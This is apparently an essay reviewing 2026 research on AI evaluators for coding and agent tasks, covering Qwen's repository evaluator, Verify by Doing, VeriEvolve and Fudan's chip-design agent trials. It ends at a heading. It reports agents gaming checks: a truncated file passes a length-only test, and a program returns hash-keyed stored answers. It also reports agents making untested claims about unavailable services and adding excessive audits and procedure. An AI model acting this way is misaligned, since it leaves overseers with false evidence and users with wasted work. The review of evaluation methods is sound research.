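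Qwen's argument for an overall score is still reasonable, since a crash on startup matters more than a missing option. But instead of forming a single impression, the evaluator could give its checklist items different weights before it inspects the code, which would show how they combine into a score. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) takes this approach for changes to existing programs. One agent studies the program as it was before the change and writes weighted criteria without ever seeing the builder's solution, so the criteria can't depend on it. A separate judge then applies them to the new code.

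### Training a model on the evaluator's choices

The Qwen Team built the evaluator mainly to improve other models. In one experiment, an unnamed in-house model built repositories from specifications, and the team used simple rules to remove obvious failures, such as empty repositories. This left 19,050 records of how the model had built a repository. The same model then acted as the evaluator, and the team kept the records whose repositories scored at least 8, about half of them.

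The team trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 Turbo, on these records, on a random sample of the same size, and on all of them. Before training, its score for building repositories was 11.41. During training it developed as follows:

| Training data | Records | 150 steps | 300 steps | About 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Evaluator's choice | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
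| All records | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

The model trained on the evaluator's selection of records finished 1.91 points ahead of the one trained on a random sample, and the Qwen Team takes this as confirmation that the evaluator recognizes quality. That may be right, but the difference could also be chance. Each result comes from a single training run, and the score of the model trained on all records fell by 2 points and then rose by 3.6 between checkpoints.

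After longer training, using all the records gave the best result, 24.75. So the evaluator seems most useful when training time is short, though running it on 19,050 repositories also takes compute.

The same model built and judged the repositories, so the evaluator could remove only the faults that this model can recognize, and the smaller model may have learned the rest. Checking whether several attempts by one model agree would not reveal them either. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did professional tasks ten times each, and 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong.

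The in-house model also scored its own work fairly high, giving about half of the repositories an 8 or more. In the comparison of models, the evaluators gave such scores to roughly a third of the repositories, all built by a mix of models. The in-house model may be a better builder, or it may be too lenient with code like its own. The published figures can't distinguish these explanations. Leniency would be a particular problem in training because, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out, a model can learn to exploit an error that always goes in the same direction.

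An evaluator that works well now may not keep up with better builders. When Ding and colleagues published their benchmark in December 2025, the best agent passed about 40% of the hidden tests. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists a score of 75.3% for Claude Opus 5. Stronger builders probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes from which Qwen's evaluator learned to tell good work from bad. The Qwen Team therefore wants to update the evaluator whenever the builder improves, which is a slower kind of revision than changing the checks during a task.

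### A discovered standard measured against a known one

Most of the standard for these tasks was already written down, though the Qwen Team presents them as having open specifications. Ding and colleagues had people write each document by working backwards from a finished library and its tests. The documents average 18,800 tokens (pieces of words), far longer than the one-sentence requests for Rajasekaran's apps, and must describe everything the tests check. When an agent failed a test in trial runs, an engineer checked whether the document had caused the failure and corrected it if so. The builder's choices were mostly about how to write the library.

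Turning such a long document into a checklist is still difficult, and the evaluator has to decide which details matter. But the evaluator can do well without discovering anything the document leaves out. The validation is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a short request from a shopkeeper.

A deeper problem is that scoring against hidden tests can penalize an evaluator for discovering part of the standard that the test writers missed. Suppose a booking library has 16 hidden tests, each for a different requirement, and none covers double bookings. Version A passes all 16 but double-books the mechanic. Version B prevents double bookings but fails one test, about the date format. An evaluator that discovers the double-booking problem and correctly prefers B scores a miss, with a regret of 1/16, or about 0.06. Another evaluator that never considers double bookings gets full marks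 for choosing A.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the fixed tests of five coding benchmarks, and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. For each suspected violation, an agent wrote a new test, which counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behavior. In one task, a program had to produce a smaller compressed file. The coding agent cut the end off a valid file, which ruined it, but the solution passed because the official test compared only the lengths.

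The benchmark Qwen used was not among the five. Its documents and tests may match more closely, because people wrote the documents to fit the tests. That would make the hidden tests a fairer measure of compliance, but it would also leave the evaluator less to discover. TestJack has a similar limit, since it discards any new test that the reference solution fails. It can find requirements that the test writers forgot, but not ones that the reference solution also misses.

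Hidden tests are still useful for catching a bad evaluator. An evaluator that prefers repositories that fail most of their tests is almost certainly wrong. Measures based on the tests become less informative as the evaluator improves, because a larger share of its disagreements with the tests may then come from flaws in the tests. Someone would have to check those disagreements one by one to find out.

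The Qwen Team had data that could help with this. For another part of the project, it used a model to classify Alibaba engineers' reactions to a coding assistant in more than 125,000 conversations. Of the complaints, 57% concerned faulty execution, 21% misunderstandings and 9% omissions. After seeing the result, some engineers said they wanted things their first request had not mentioned. The Qwen Team used these reactions to train models, but did not check whether its repository evaluator would have raised the same complaints.

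## Verify by Doing: an evaluator that revises its checks

The Qwen Team revised its evaluator by hand and had hidden tests to show whether a revision helped. An agent working on a real request has no such tests. Yet *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-improving agent systems assume a reliable measure of success already exists. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the builder and the evaluator try to work without such a measure. Both revise how they work during a single task, using only the request, the files that came with it, and what they can find out with their tools.

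One of Lin and colleagues' tasks is a tour budget. The workbook has to show which costs and revenues belong to the tour manager and which to the production company, add them up correctly, and give revenue after tax. The initial evaluator checked for the right labels and column headers and found them, but a workbook can have these and still contain wrong numbers. A revised evaluator read the expense and revenue cells. The researchers later used those cells to confirm nine sums and seven after-tax figures.

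Even this leaves one requirement unchecked. If the tour manager paid a $4,000 hotel bill and the workbook lists it under the production company, the combined total is still correct, and only the source records can show who paid.

### One round

The builder and the evaluator each have a harness with instructions, a working rubric and *skills*, which are written procedures an agent can load when needed. Both harnesses start fresh with each task, and the model's weights never change.

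In the first round, the builder makes two attempts, the evaluator inspects them, and the system keeps the better one. An editor then proposes changes to the builder's harness, the evaluator's, or both. The second and third rounds test such proposals:

1. The current builder and the proposed builder each make a fresh attempt. Both receive the same temporary checks, but only the proposed builder gets the lasting changes.
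2. The current evaluator and the proposed evaluator inspect the same outputs. They open files, read the saved state of applications, and run short programs. This is *active inspection*, as opposed to reading the builder's record of what it did.
3. A reviewer compares the two evaluators' reports, and the system decides which evaluator to keep.
4. A selector uses the findings of the evaluator that the system kept to choose the best output so far, which may come from an earlier round.
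5. The system decides separately whether to keep the proposed builder.
6. If another round remains, the editor reads the findings and the history, including rejected proposals, and proposes new changes.

For each finding, the evaluator names an output, makes a claim about it, records what it observed and where, and states how far the observation supports the claim. Reading the workbook's cells can support the claim that the combined column equals the sum of the two payers' columns, but not a claim about who paid for the hotel.

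In the budget task, the reviewer preferred the evaluator that read the cells, and the system adopted it. The system kept the workbook it had already chosen, so a better evaluator does not necessarily change the choice.

### The rules for keeping a change

Let $\Phi$ be the current evaluator, $\tilde\Phi$ the proposed one, and $\Phi^+$ the one the system keeps. The reviewer votes twice, reading the two reports in opposite orders, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the evaluators it prefers. $V_E$ means that the trial of the proposed evaluator was completed and valid. The rule is

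$$\Phi^{+} = \begin{cases} \tilde\Phi & \text{if } V_E \text{ and } v_1 = v_2 = \tilde\Phi, \\ \Phi & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposal has to win in both orders because language models comparing two texts are often influenced by which comes first. A reviewer that always preferred the first report would vote once for each evaluator, and the current one would stay. A reviewer that picked at random would adopt a worthless proposal half the time with one vote, but only a quarter of the time with two independent votes. The rule does not protect against biases unrelated to order, such as a preference for long reports. The reviewer is told that more queries and confident prose are not better, but this may not be enough to prevent such biases.

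The kept evaluator then inspects the eligible outputs $C$. If $F_{\Phi^+}(C)$ stands for its findings, $x$ for the task and $\Pi$ for the selector, the chosen output $z^+$ is

$$z^{+} = \Pi\bigl(x,\, C,\, F_{\Phi^{+}}(C)\bigr).$$

The rule for the builder is the strictest. Let $H$ be the current builder's harness, $\tilde H$ the proposed one, and $b$ the fresh output that the proposed builder made. Then

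$$H^{+} = \begin{cases} \tilde H & \text{if } V_A,\; z^{+} = b,\; s_1 \text{ and } s_2, \\ H & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$V_A$ means that the builder's trial was valid. $s_1$ means that $b$ clearly won an initial comparison in both orders, and $s_2$ means that $b$ clearly won a later comparison against the output held so far, also in both orders.

The decisions are separate because a good output does not always come from the newest builder. In one task, the agent had to merge duplicate support tickets and report only what it had done. Both new attempts in the third round failed. But the revised evaluator reread two earlier outputs and found that the selected one mentioned tickets the agent had not changed. The system switched to the other output, which passed, and kept the same builder.

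### Fixed requirements, changing checks

The ticket task included the instruction to report only completed actions from the start, but the evaluator began checking it only later. Verify by Doing keeps the task requirements, tool permissions and adoption rules fixed, but lets the evaluator change how it interprets the requirements and what evidence it looks for.

A similar change happened in a task about following up on a webinar. Both initial attempts failed to update the customer records, and both discussed people they had not contacted, which the instructions forbade. The evaluator excused the first fault because it accepted the builder's untested claim that the record service was unavailable, and it missed the second. The editor then wrote a skill for the builder and a criterion for the evaluator, both about what the final reply may mention. In the next round, the proposed builder updated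 the records and did not discuss people it had not contacted.

The evaluator can also discover a condition that the user only hinted at. In one accounting task, the user asked for a journal of the month's revenue and warned that the status of some contracts might have changed. One attempt recorded $80,000. Another recorded $40,000 because, according to a Slack message, a project milestone was not complete and its revenue should wait. The evaluator checked that the same message had been available in the first attempt. The system chose the $40,000 journal, which passed the benchmark's checks.

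The evaluator cannot always tell whether such a condition is binding. In a sales task, a company email required a tracking reference in every message of a certain kind, but the user had not mentioned one. The evaluator confirmed that the builder could have read the email and that the builder's message lacked the reference, then left open whether the policy applied. Leaving this open avoids inventing requirements, which were so harmful in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but it might also let a real omission pass.

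How much the evaluator may discover depends partly on its instructions. For office workflows, Lin and colleagues tell it to judge against the request rather than "the most elaborate workflow". For professional documents, they also let it derive a criterion from a "justified necessary implication" of the task. Under that wording, a booking page for the bicycle shop would presumably have to prevent double bookings, even though the shopkeeper never asked for this.

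### Results on three benchmarks

Lin and colleagues used three sets of tasks. AutomationBench has 600 office workflows in areas such as finance, sales and customer support. The banking set has 97 tasks in which an agent must follow a bank's policies in what it says and does. GDPval consists of professional deliverables, and Lin and colleagues used the 133 of its 220 public tasks that their text and document tools could handle. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 filled every role, and each figure is the average of three runs:

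| Method | AutomationBench (pass rate) | Banking (pass rate) | GDPval (rubric score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Without active inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Without evaluator revision | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Reference given real scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

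For "best of six", the initial evaluator chooses among six independent attempts. The last row shows a different method, for reference, that improves only the builder but sees the benchmark's scores while it works. The other methods never see those scores.

On AutomationBench, Verify by Doing beats best of six by 5.8 points, or by 4.2 points if the evaluator never changes. Most of the lead therefore comes from other parts of the method, such as improving the builder. The 1.6-point difference is smaller than the full method's standard deviation between runs, which was 1.9 points, so on this benchmark alone it could be chance. However, the reduced versions did worse on all three sets, which makes it more likely that both active inspection and revision help.

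With a second model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the full method scored 48.4% on AutomationBench, 57.4% on banking and 84.7% on GDPval, again beating every method that worked without real scores. Lin and colleagues report results for the two reduced versions only with DeepSeek.

### Choosing better from the same outputs

A further test separates the effect of choosing from that of building. After the first round, with two attempts to choose from, Verify by Doing passed 30.0% of AutomationBench. Best of six, with the same initial evaluator, passed 31.2%, so four more attempts helped little. Either the extra attempts rarely succeeded where the others had failed, or the evaluator did not select the ones that did.

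Lin and colleagues gave different evaluators the same six outputs for each task. The initial evaluator's choices passed 31.2% of the time, while those of the final evaluators from Verify by Doing passed 35.8% of the time. The average share of requirements that the chosen outputs met rose from 67.4% to 69.8%. Since the evaluators all chose from the same outputs, the initial evaluator must have been overlooking good ones.

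In one of these tasks, the agent had to send invoices to sponsors and list only the sponsors it had acted on. Two of the outputs recorded the same three invoices, worth $7,200, but one also listed five sponsors the agent had skipped. Using the initial evaluator's findings, the selector changed its preference when the order of the two outputs was reversed, and the tie-breaking rule chose the faulty one. The revised evaluator checked the final reply against the instruction, and the selector chose the correct output in both orders.

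This is the best evidence that revising the checks helps, but the revised evaluators had an advantage because each had already inspected other attempts at the same task before judging these six. The test therefore shows that an evaluator can learn about a task while working on it, but not that it becomes better at evaluation in general. Verify by Doing resets the evaluator before the next task.

### Costs and remaining errors

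Verify by Doing makes six attempts per task, like best of six, but also does additional work to inspect, review, select and edit. On AutomationBench and banking, Lin and colleagues capped this additional work at 40 model responses per task. The AutomationBench pass rate rose from 30.0% after the first round to 34.3% after the second and 37.0% after the third, so the third round added less than the second.

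The method also needs tasks it can repeat. Sending a real sponsor six versions of an invoice would be worse than sending one imperfect version. In the benchmarks, every attempt changes its own copy of the application's records. An agent whose actions are irreversible would need a similar copy to practice on.

More inspection can still lead to a worse choice. In one task about overdue invoices, the system had a passing report after two rounds. In the third, the evaluator mistook the time a file was written for the report's business date. It concluded that all six invoices belonged in the oldest category, and the system replaced the passing report with a failing one.

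The evaluator sometimes excuses errors too. In a task that scored customers' accounts, one output gave a customer 50 points and another gave 35. The evaluator noticed the difference but treated it as immaterial because both scores fell in the "yellow" category. The system still submitted the correct output but rejected the new builder that produced it, because $b$ had not clearly won.

Lin and colleagues used the real scores afterwards to measure how well the rule for builders works. Of the 419 proposed builders whose output was worse than the comparison builder's, the rule rejected 374 (89.3%) and accepted 45. It also accepted 156 that were better, so about one in five accepted changes with a clear result was harmful. The rule rejected another 523 proposals, but the published counts do not separate improvements from ties and invalid trials. It may be rejecting many good changes in order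 to keep out the bad ones.

### How isolated the evaluator is

The builder and the evaluator have separate instructions, but in each run the same model filled both roles, as well as those of reviewer, selector and editor. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these roles may share errors. Reversing the order of the reports does not remove shared errors. The experiments also cannot show how much a different evaluator model would help, since no run used one.

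The evaluator also sees the builder's actions and claims, which is how it came to believe that the record service was unavailable. The revised evaluator did not need that claim hidden, because it looked up the customer in the application's saved state and found the record that the new builder had created. In a task about sending out a press release, both builders reported that a contact spreadsheet did not exist, but the evaluator found it by trying another way to read it. These cases support letting an evaluator see the builder's claims if it can check them independently, though it must first think to doubt them.

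The builder also learns from the evaluator. The editor used the discovery of the spreadsheet to instruct the builder, which then sent the press release to the right outlets. This is useful, but it also teaches the builder what the evaluator will check. Feedback removes the omissions the evaluator has noticed and leaves the ones both overlook. As a result, the chance $c$ that the evaluator shares the builder's oversight moves toward 1 among the remaining omissions. A clean report after three rounds is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from a new evaluator.

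A different model, GPT-5.6-sol, graded the GDPval deliverables after the work was finished, so the benchmark scores do not depend on DeepSeek's evaluation of its own work.

### Replacing an evaluator by its score on known cases

Verify by Doing relies on a reviewer's opinion to decide whether to replace an evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) requires outside evidence instead. Its system searches for better agents in stages and freezes the evaluator during each stage. A challenger can replace the evaluator only between stages, and only if it scores strictly higher on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

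Even an evaluator selected using human labels can be biased. In the experiments on scientific papers, one such reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. But this correction treats all of those earlier acceptances as mistakes, and some may have been correct.

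Among the methods without real scores, the Red Queen method came closest to Lin and colleagues' own method in their AutomationBench test, scoring 33.7% to their 37.0%. They had to replace its labeled examples with judgments about how well each evaluator's report fitted the evidence, and its search had only six attempts. The comparison is fair for a task without labels, but it is weak evidence of how the method performs as designed.

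### VeriEvolve: freeze the evaluator, then measure it

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) also builds an evaluator from the request, but freezes it before the search for a better builder begins. Claude reads the task and the initial files, invents correct results, wrong results and near misses, and writes a program that must tell them apart. This program guides the search, and Li and colleagues revise it only between searches. They then compare its verdicts with those of an outside verifier that experts wrote for the benchmark and that no model in the system sees.

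On 30 tasks about organizing files, the evaluators agreed with the outside verifier on all 141 invented cases. This is weak evidence, because Claude had written both the cases and the evaluators. A better test used 122 distinct results that agents produced later, while working on the tasks:

| Outside verifier | Evaluator passes it | Evaluator fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (47) | 41 | 6 |
| Wrong (75) | 3 | 72 |

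The evaluators passed 4.0% of the wrong results and failed 12.8% of the correct ones. These rates may not hold for ordinary attempts, because Li and colleagues kept only the result that the evaluator rated highest in each round.

How far a user can trust a pass also depends on the builder. If $q$ is the share of results that are correct, $f$ the rate of false passes and $g$ the rate of false failures, the share of passed results that are wrong is

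$$W = \frac{f(1-q)}{f(1-q) + (1-g)\,q}.$$

With the rates above, $W$ is about 0.5% for a builder right nine times in ten, but 29% for one right one time in ten. In the experiment, a weaker model, GLM-5.2, ended with 21 results that the evaluators passed, three of which were wrong. Claude ended with 30 passed results, and all of them were correct.

One of the three wrong results came from a task in which the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder file in every empty folder. The evaluator checked only five of the eight empty folders. The invented cases had not exposed this gap because the one about missing placeholders left out all eight.

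The evaluators failed correct work more readily than they passed wrong work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency, but stronger, in evaluators that models wrote before any attempt existed. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, their system's evaluators accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Some evaluators written with other systems checked for one exact, guessed answer and rejected everything else. Anyone who writes checks in advance has to guess what good work will look like, and may make that guess a requirement.

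Despite these errors, the frozen evaluators were useful guides. During the search, GLM-5.2's correct results rose from 6 to 18 of 30 tasks, and Claude's rose from 27 to 30. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts, since Li and colleagues did not compare the search with an equal number of unguided attempts.

"Verify by Doing" repairs an evaluator by comparing a wrong result that the evaluator passed with a correct one from Claude and turning the differences into new test cases. The revised evaluator must accept the correct result, reject all earlier false passes and keep its previous verdicts on the invented cases. This repaired all three evaluators. GLM-5.2 then solved the folder task but not the other two, so the remaining difficulty in those two tasks was building a correct result.

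The repair still depends on the outside verifier to identify the false passes and confirm that Claude's result is correct. Without the verifier, the system could flag every passed GLM-5.2 result that differed from Claude's. Li and colleagues found that this would have caught all three errors but also flagged ten of the 18 correct results, often for harmless differences in file contents.

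## Chip-design research at Fudan: a fixed goal with the wrong tests

In VeriEvolve and Verify by Doing, a model had to work out what a request required. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight research projects at Fudan University in Shanghai in which agents looked for new algorithms for chip-design software. Here, people set a firm goal at the start, but several of the tests could not show whether the agents had reached it. The one faculty member and seven students who took part chose several topics they knew little about and tried not to tell the agents which approach to take.

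| Trial | What the agents looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanning trees | Wiring with a short total length and short paths from the source | A method that keeps both within twice their minimum |
| Logic optimization | Redundant actions in an existing tool | 40 actions reduced to 31 |
| Global placement | Better positions for a chip's cells | Useful parts, but a missed target |
| Hypergraph contraction | Cells that a tool can safely merge before dividing a circuit | A test for safe merges |
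| Clock trees | Timing schedules that a fixed clock network can deliver | Fewer solver calls, but a slower method overall |
| Remapping | Faster replacements for groups of gates | Better estimates, sometimes worse circuits |
| Rewriting | A cheaper way to compare replacements | The same choices with less computation |
| FPGA optimization | A general way to improve circuits for reconfigurable chips | Stored solutions at first, an actual method later |

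### Three rules

The trials followed three rules:

1. *A demanding goal.* The researchers specified what would count as success, such as a general proof or a program that beats a fixed comparison. An agent could not quietly narrow the goal by solving a special case or improving a substitute measure.
2. *An evaluator other than the author.* The agent that produced a result did not decide whether it passed. Separate programs that the agent could not rewrite scored engineering work, and proofs faced independent attempts to refute them. The evaluator judged the proof or the running program, not the agent's description of it.
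3. *Long unsupervised attempts.* In several projects, agents had to work for at least eight hours and also reach the goal before they could stop.

To discourage agents from giving up, some prompts stated that "the final goal is achievable". Others added that earlier approaches could not reach it. Agents could use these statements to guide their search, but not as assumptions in a proof.

The second rule separates the evaluator's role but does not make its errors independent. *Provably Good Prim-Dijkstra Revisited* (Zhu, 2026), which covers the spanning-tree trial, describes the same model working on an exact solution in two branches. One had no access to earlier research, while the other had papers and code. Both arrived at nearly the same design and got stuck at the same gap. Zhu plausibly attributes this to the structure of the problem, but the branches may also have shared the model's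 tendencies.

The trials cannot show how much the rules helped, because there was no comparison group without them. Zhu and colleagues are a small group reporting on their own work. AI wrote all the prose of their account, and the supervisor estimated the hours of human attention afterwards. Seven of the trials have separate papers, but the placement trial does not. Their reports of failure are probably more reliable than their reports of success, since researchers have little reason to invent failures.

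### A program that returned stored answers

An FPGA is a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A design tool turns a circuit into a network of small programmable units, and the agents had to write a program that could improve any such network without changing what it computes.

The early program passed hundreds of checks, which established that it ran and that the circuits it returned computed the right functions. But the program was using a hash of the input (a short code computed from the file) to pick from an archive of good solutions. The checks had not tested whether it could improve a circuit it did not already have an answer for. Tests on inputs missing from the archive showed that the claimed general optimizer did not exist.

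More checks of the same kind would not have helped. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the program is a general optimizer and $S$ the hypothesis that it returns stored solutions. If the checks are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ passes:

$$\frac{P(G \mid n\text{ passes})}{P(S \mid n\text{ passes})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(S)} \left(\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid S)}\right)^{n}.$$

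A working program of either kind passes on an archived circuit, so the fraction in parentheses is 1 and the odds stay the same after one check or 500. On new circuits, a general optimizer should often find an improvement, while the archive contains none. A few new circuits are therefore better evidence of which kind of program it is than any number of archived ones. In engineering terms, the checks verified the circuits without validating the program.

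*FAPO* (Hao and Zhu, 2026) presents the method that the project developed later. The method copies units that feed too many others and divides their connections among the copies. On a public set of circuits, it reduced the product of area and estimated delay by 12% to 14.5% on average, depending on which tool had made the starting network. The full search beat a simpler version by about 0.6%, both on the eight circuits used in development and on the remaining ones. That advantage is small, but a program that had merely memorized the development circuits would have lost it on the others.

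They then simulated the physical layout of 14 circuits and found that delays fell by 6.8% on average. But they chose these 14 because the estimate had already improved, so the result doesn't show how delays would change in the other five circuits in the set.

### A better estimate and a worse circuit

Remapping replaces a group of gates with others that compute the same function, to try to make signals arrive sooner. Trying every replacement in the full design is slow, so the agents used an estimate of the physical behavior. Their exact optimizer solved the problem correctly under this estimate, but a circuit that was better by the estimate could turn out worse when the researchers ran the physical design steps.

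In *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain why the tool's estimate can differ from the actual result. New gates need space, so the tool may have to disturb the cells around them. Wires may also need detours that the estimate does not predict. A more exact optimizer would not fix this, because it would still optimize the estimate rather than the actual result.

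Their revised method still uses an estimate to propose replacements, but no longer uses it to decide which ones to keep. It puts each candidate into a copy of the design, finds legal positions for the gates, plans the wires and reruns the timing analysis. It keeps the candidate only if timing improves on one of two measures without getting noticeably worse on the other, and a combined cost falls. Only two of nine designs received a replacement.

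Much of the new method's advantage comes from its check, which keeps out harmful changes. This makes the published comparison easy to misread. Jiang and colleagues report that the average worst timing violation was 86.7% smaller than with PigMap3, an earlier remapping tool, but their method left the original gates alone on seven of the nine designs. In a second comparison, with two other tools, it changed none of the seven designs and still had violations about half as large as theirs.

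Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the first comparison measures the complete process and not the gain from remapping. For the two designs that changed, they report improvements of 49 and 1,976 picoseconds before a standard repair step. That step might have produced some of the same improvement on the original gates. They could find out by running the repair step on both designs with and without the replacement.

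### Sound parts and a missed target

A placement program, or placer, decides where a chip's cells go, keeping wires short without crowding the cells. The goal was a 5% improvement in a complete placer on two sets of benchmarks. The agents proved theorems for restricted cases, analyzed substitute measures and implemented useful components. Checks showed that these parts were sound, but not whether they would help when combined. For example, a better starting arrangement may help little if later steps move most of the cells. A run of the complete placer showed that it missed the target on both sets.

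Unlike in the FPGA and remapping trials, the goal here included the test that would decide success. But the agents could pass many smaller tests without getting much closer to passing that one. The rule against narrowing the goal was valuable because the researchers rejected theorems that became easy only by abandoning the intended problem. With a looser goal, the agents could have presented those theorems as a success.

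Clock trees posed a similar problem. A chip's clock signal has to reach different parts at suitable times, but a fixed network can deliver only some schedules. In *Beyond No-Good Benders Cuts*, Song and Zhu (2026) developed certificates that show why a schedule is impossible, so that a program can rule out other schedules too. This reduced the number of calls to the component that checks schedules, but that number measured only the work the method was designed to reduce. Solving the whole problem at once was still faster on the models they tested.

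Rewriting was easier to evaluate because its goal was to make the same choices with less work. *Batch Before You Time* (Su, 2026) compared the program's choices with those of an exhaustive method and found that they matched in all 250 decisions. The program needed about a third fewer of the computationally demanding timing evaluations. Zhu and colleagues report that this advantage shrank against stronger alternatives.

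### Checks that can change the next decision

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a useful check is one that changes the next decision. An example from the contraction trial uses just four cells. To divide a large circuit into two blocks, a tool first merges closely connected cells to make the problem smaller, then tries to cut as few connections as possible. Merging the most closely connected pair looks safe.

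Deng, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Hypergraph Contraction via Capacity-Aware Repair Certificates*, give a counterexample with cells a, b, c and d. Three connections join two cells each (ab, ad and bc) and two join three cells each (abc and abd). A block can hold at most two cells, so there are three possible divisions:

| Division | Connections cut | Total |
|---|---|---|
| a and d, b and c | ab, abc, abd | 3 |
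| a and b, c and d | ad, bc, abc, abd | 4 |
| a and c, b and d | ab, ad, bc, abc, abd | 5 |

Cells a and b share three connections, more than any other pair, but the best division separates them. Merging them rules out that division and raises the lowest possible total from 3 to 4. This example disproves the general claim, even if such merges worked on thousands of other circuits.

The agents therefore needed a condition for safe merges. Deng and colleagues' basic test certifies a pair of cells for merging if, whenever a division separates them, one can move into the other's block without overfilling it or increasing the cut. Here the pair fails because either move would put three cells in a block that holds two. On 40 larger circuits, adding certified merges to an existing tool reduced the sum of its best cuts by 3.4% and increased its running time by 11%.

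The spanning-tree trial makes it harder to say what counts as a useful check. Let $L$ be a tree's total length and $R$ its longest path from the source, and let $M$ and $\Delta$ be the smallest possible values of $L$ and $R$, respectively. The agents conjectured that one of two constructions would always keep both $L \le 2M$ and $R \le 2\Delta$. Zhu reports that the conjecture passed more than half a million tests, then failed on an arrangement of 58 points, where $M$ was 57 and $L$ was 117, just over the limit of 114.

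This counterexample led the agents to stop limiting the path to each point separately and to limit only the longest path. Within 53 minutes, they had a new construction with an adjustable threshold $H$:

$$R \le \Delta + H, \qquad L \le M\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{H}\right).$$

Setting $H = \Delta$ provably keeps both quantities within twice their minimum, but the proof did not show whether the method was competitive. On 26 of 28 development cases, the version with the guarantee did worse than the published methods combined. The versions that added further search matched or beat those methods on all 28.

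The half million passed tests changed no decision, so they were useless if a check is useful only when it does, but nobody could have known that in advance. Zhu and colleagues also ask whether a check could change the argument or algorithm, which is a better question to ask before running it. Any of the tests could have refuted the conjecture, although further tests of similar cases became less likely to do so. The FPGA program's equivalence checks could never have shown that it was not a general optimizer.

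### The cost of checking settled points

In the logic-optimization trial, agents searched the source code of existing tools for actions they could remove, such as one that computed a rewritten circuit and then discarded it. In *Rethinking Logic Optimization Operators* (Zhu, 2026), other agents tried to find errors in the claims. Some of this checking was clearly worthwhile, because small counterexamples ruled out two other reductions that looked valid. Two shortcuts that survived the checks cut a tool's runtime by 11% with identical outputs on 66 circuits.

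But the agents also kept reviewing settled points. They and the harnesses organizing them sometimes required another audit before the research could continue. The placement records describe similar problems in five working environments. Of 16 selected interventions by people in this project, four cut back review or procedure, for example by limiting review to material issues. Because the researchers selected the episodes, this share is not a measured rate, and it doesn't show how much time the extra procedure took.

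Zhu and colleagues cite two studies of software agents that found comparable overhead. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task with different skills, or with none. It examines 182 cases in which both runs passed but one used more tokens and more time, including more than twice as much of at least one. In 114 cases the main cause was excessive procedure, and 67 of those involved excessive testing, debugging or rebuilding after the main work was done. Checking can therefore add substantially to the tokens or time a run uses, but these cases don't show that it is wasteful overall, because they exclude any in which a check turned a failure into a success.

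Dong and colleagues also analyzed 125 failures, and in eight of them the agent had changed its environment so that its own checks no longer matched the benchmark's. In one, the agent found the project's spreadsheet library incompatible, installed a newer copy and tested its work with that. The work failed the benchmark, which used the project's own copy. More tests in the agent's environment would not have revealed the problem.

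Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, varied how strongly the instructions encouraged agents to write new test files. Under the original instructions, GPT-5.2 rarely wrote such files and solved 359 of 500 software problems. When told to write them, it produced 19.8% more output tokens and again solved 359, because 27 newly solved problems offset 27 newly failed ones. Each condition ran only once per problem, so much of this change in which problems it solved could be chance.

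Telling two other models not to write test files saved more input tokens but may have hurt their performance. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer problems, while DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 32.9% fewer and solved nine fewer. Neither drop in problems solved was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the models work equally well either way. For Kimi, the uncertainty range for the change in the share of problems solved runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The study covers only tests that agents write for their own work, so it doesn't measure the value of a separate evaluator.

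Many of the statements in these test files printed values without checking them against a standard. On the problems it solved, in runs with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and five that check a condition. To write a check, the agent has to decide beforehand what should be true, whereas printing a value lets it see what the program does and then judge whether that is right. Some of what looks like compliance checking may therefore be an agent still discovering the standard.

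## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The Fudan researchers could keep their agents from rewriting the goal or the tests. An evaluator of an AI company is in a weaker position, because the company writes much of the standard, holds nearly all the evidence and decides who may come in. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. METR, a nonprofit from Berkeley, California, works with both. It tests the most capable models, called frontier models, and reviews the companies' arguments that developing them is safe.

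### A written threshold and an open question

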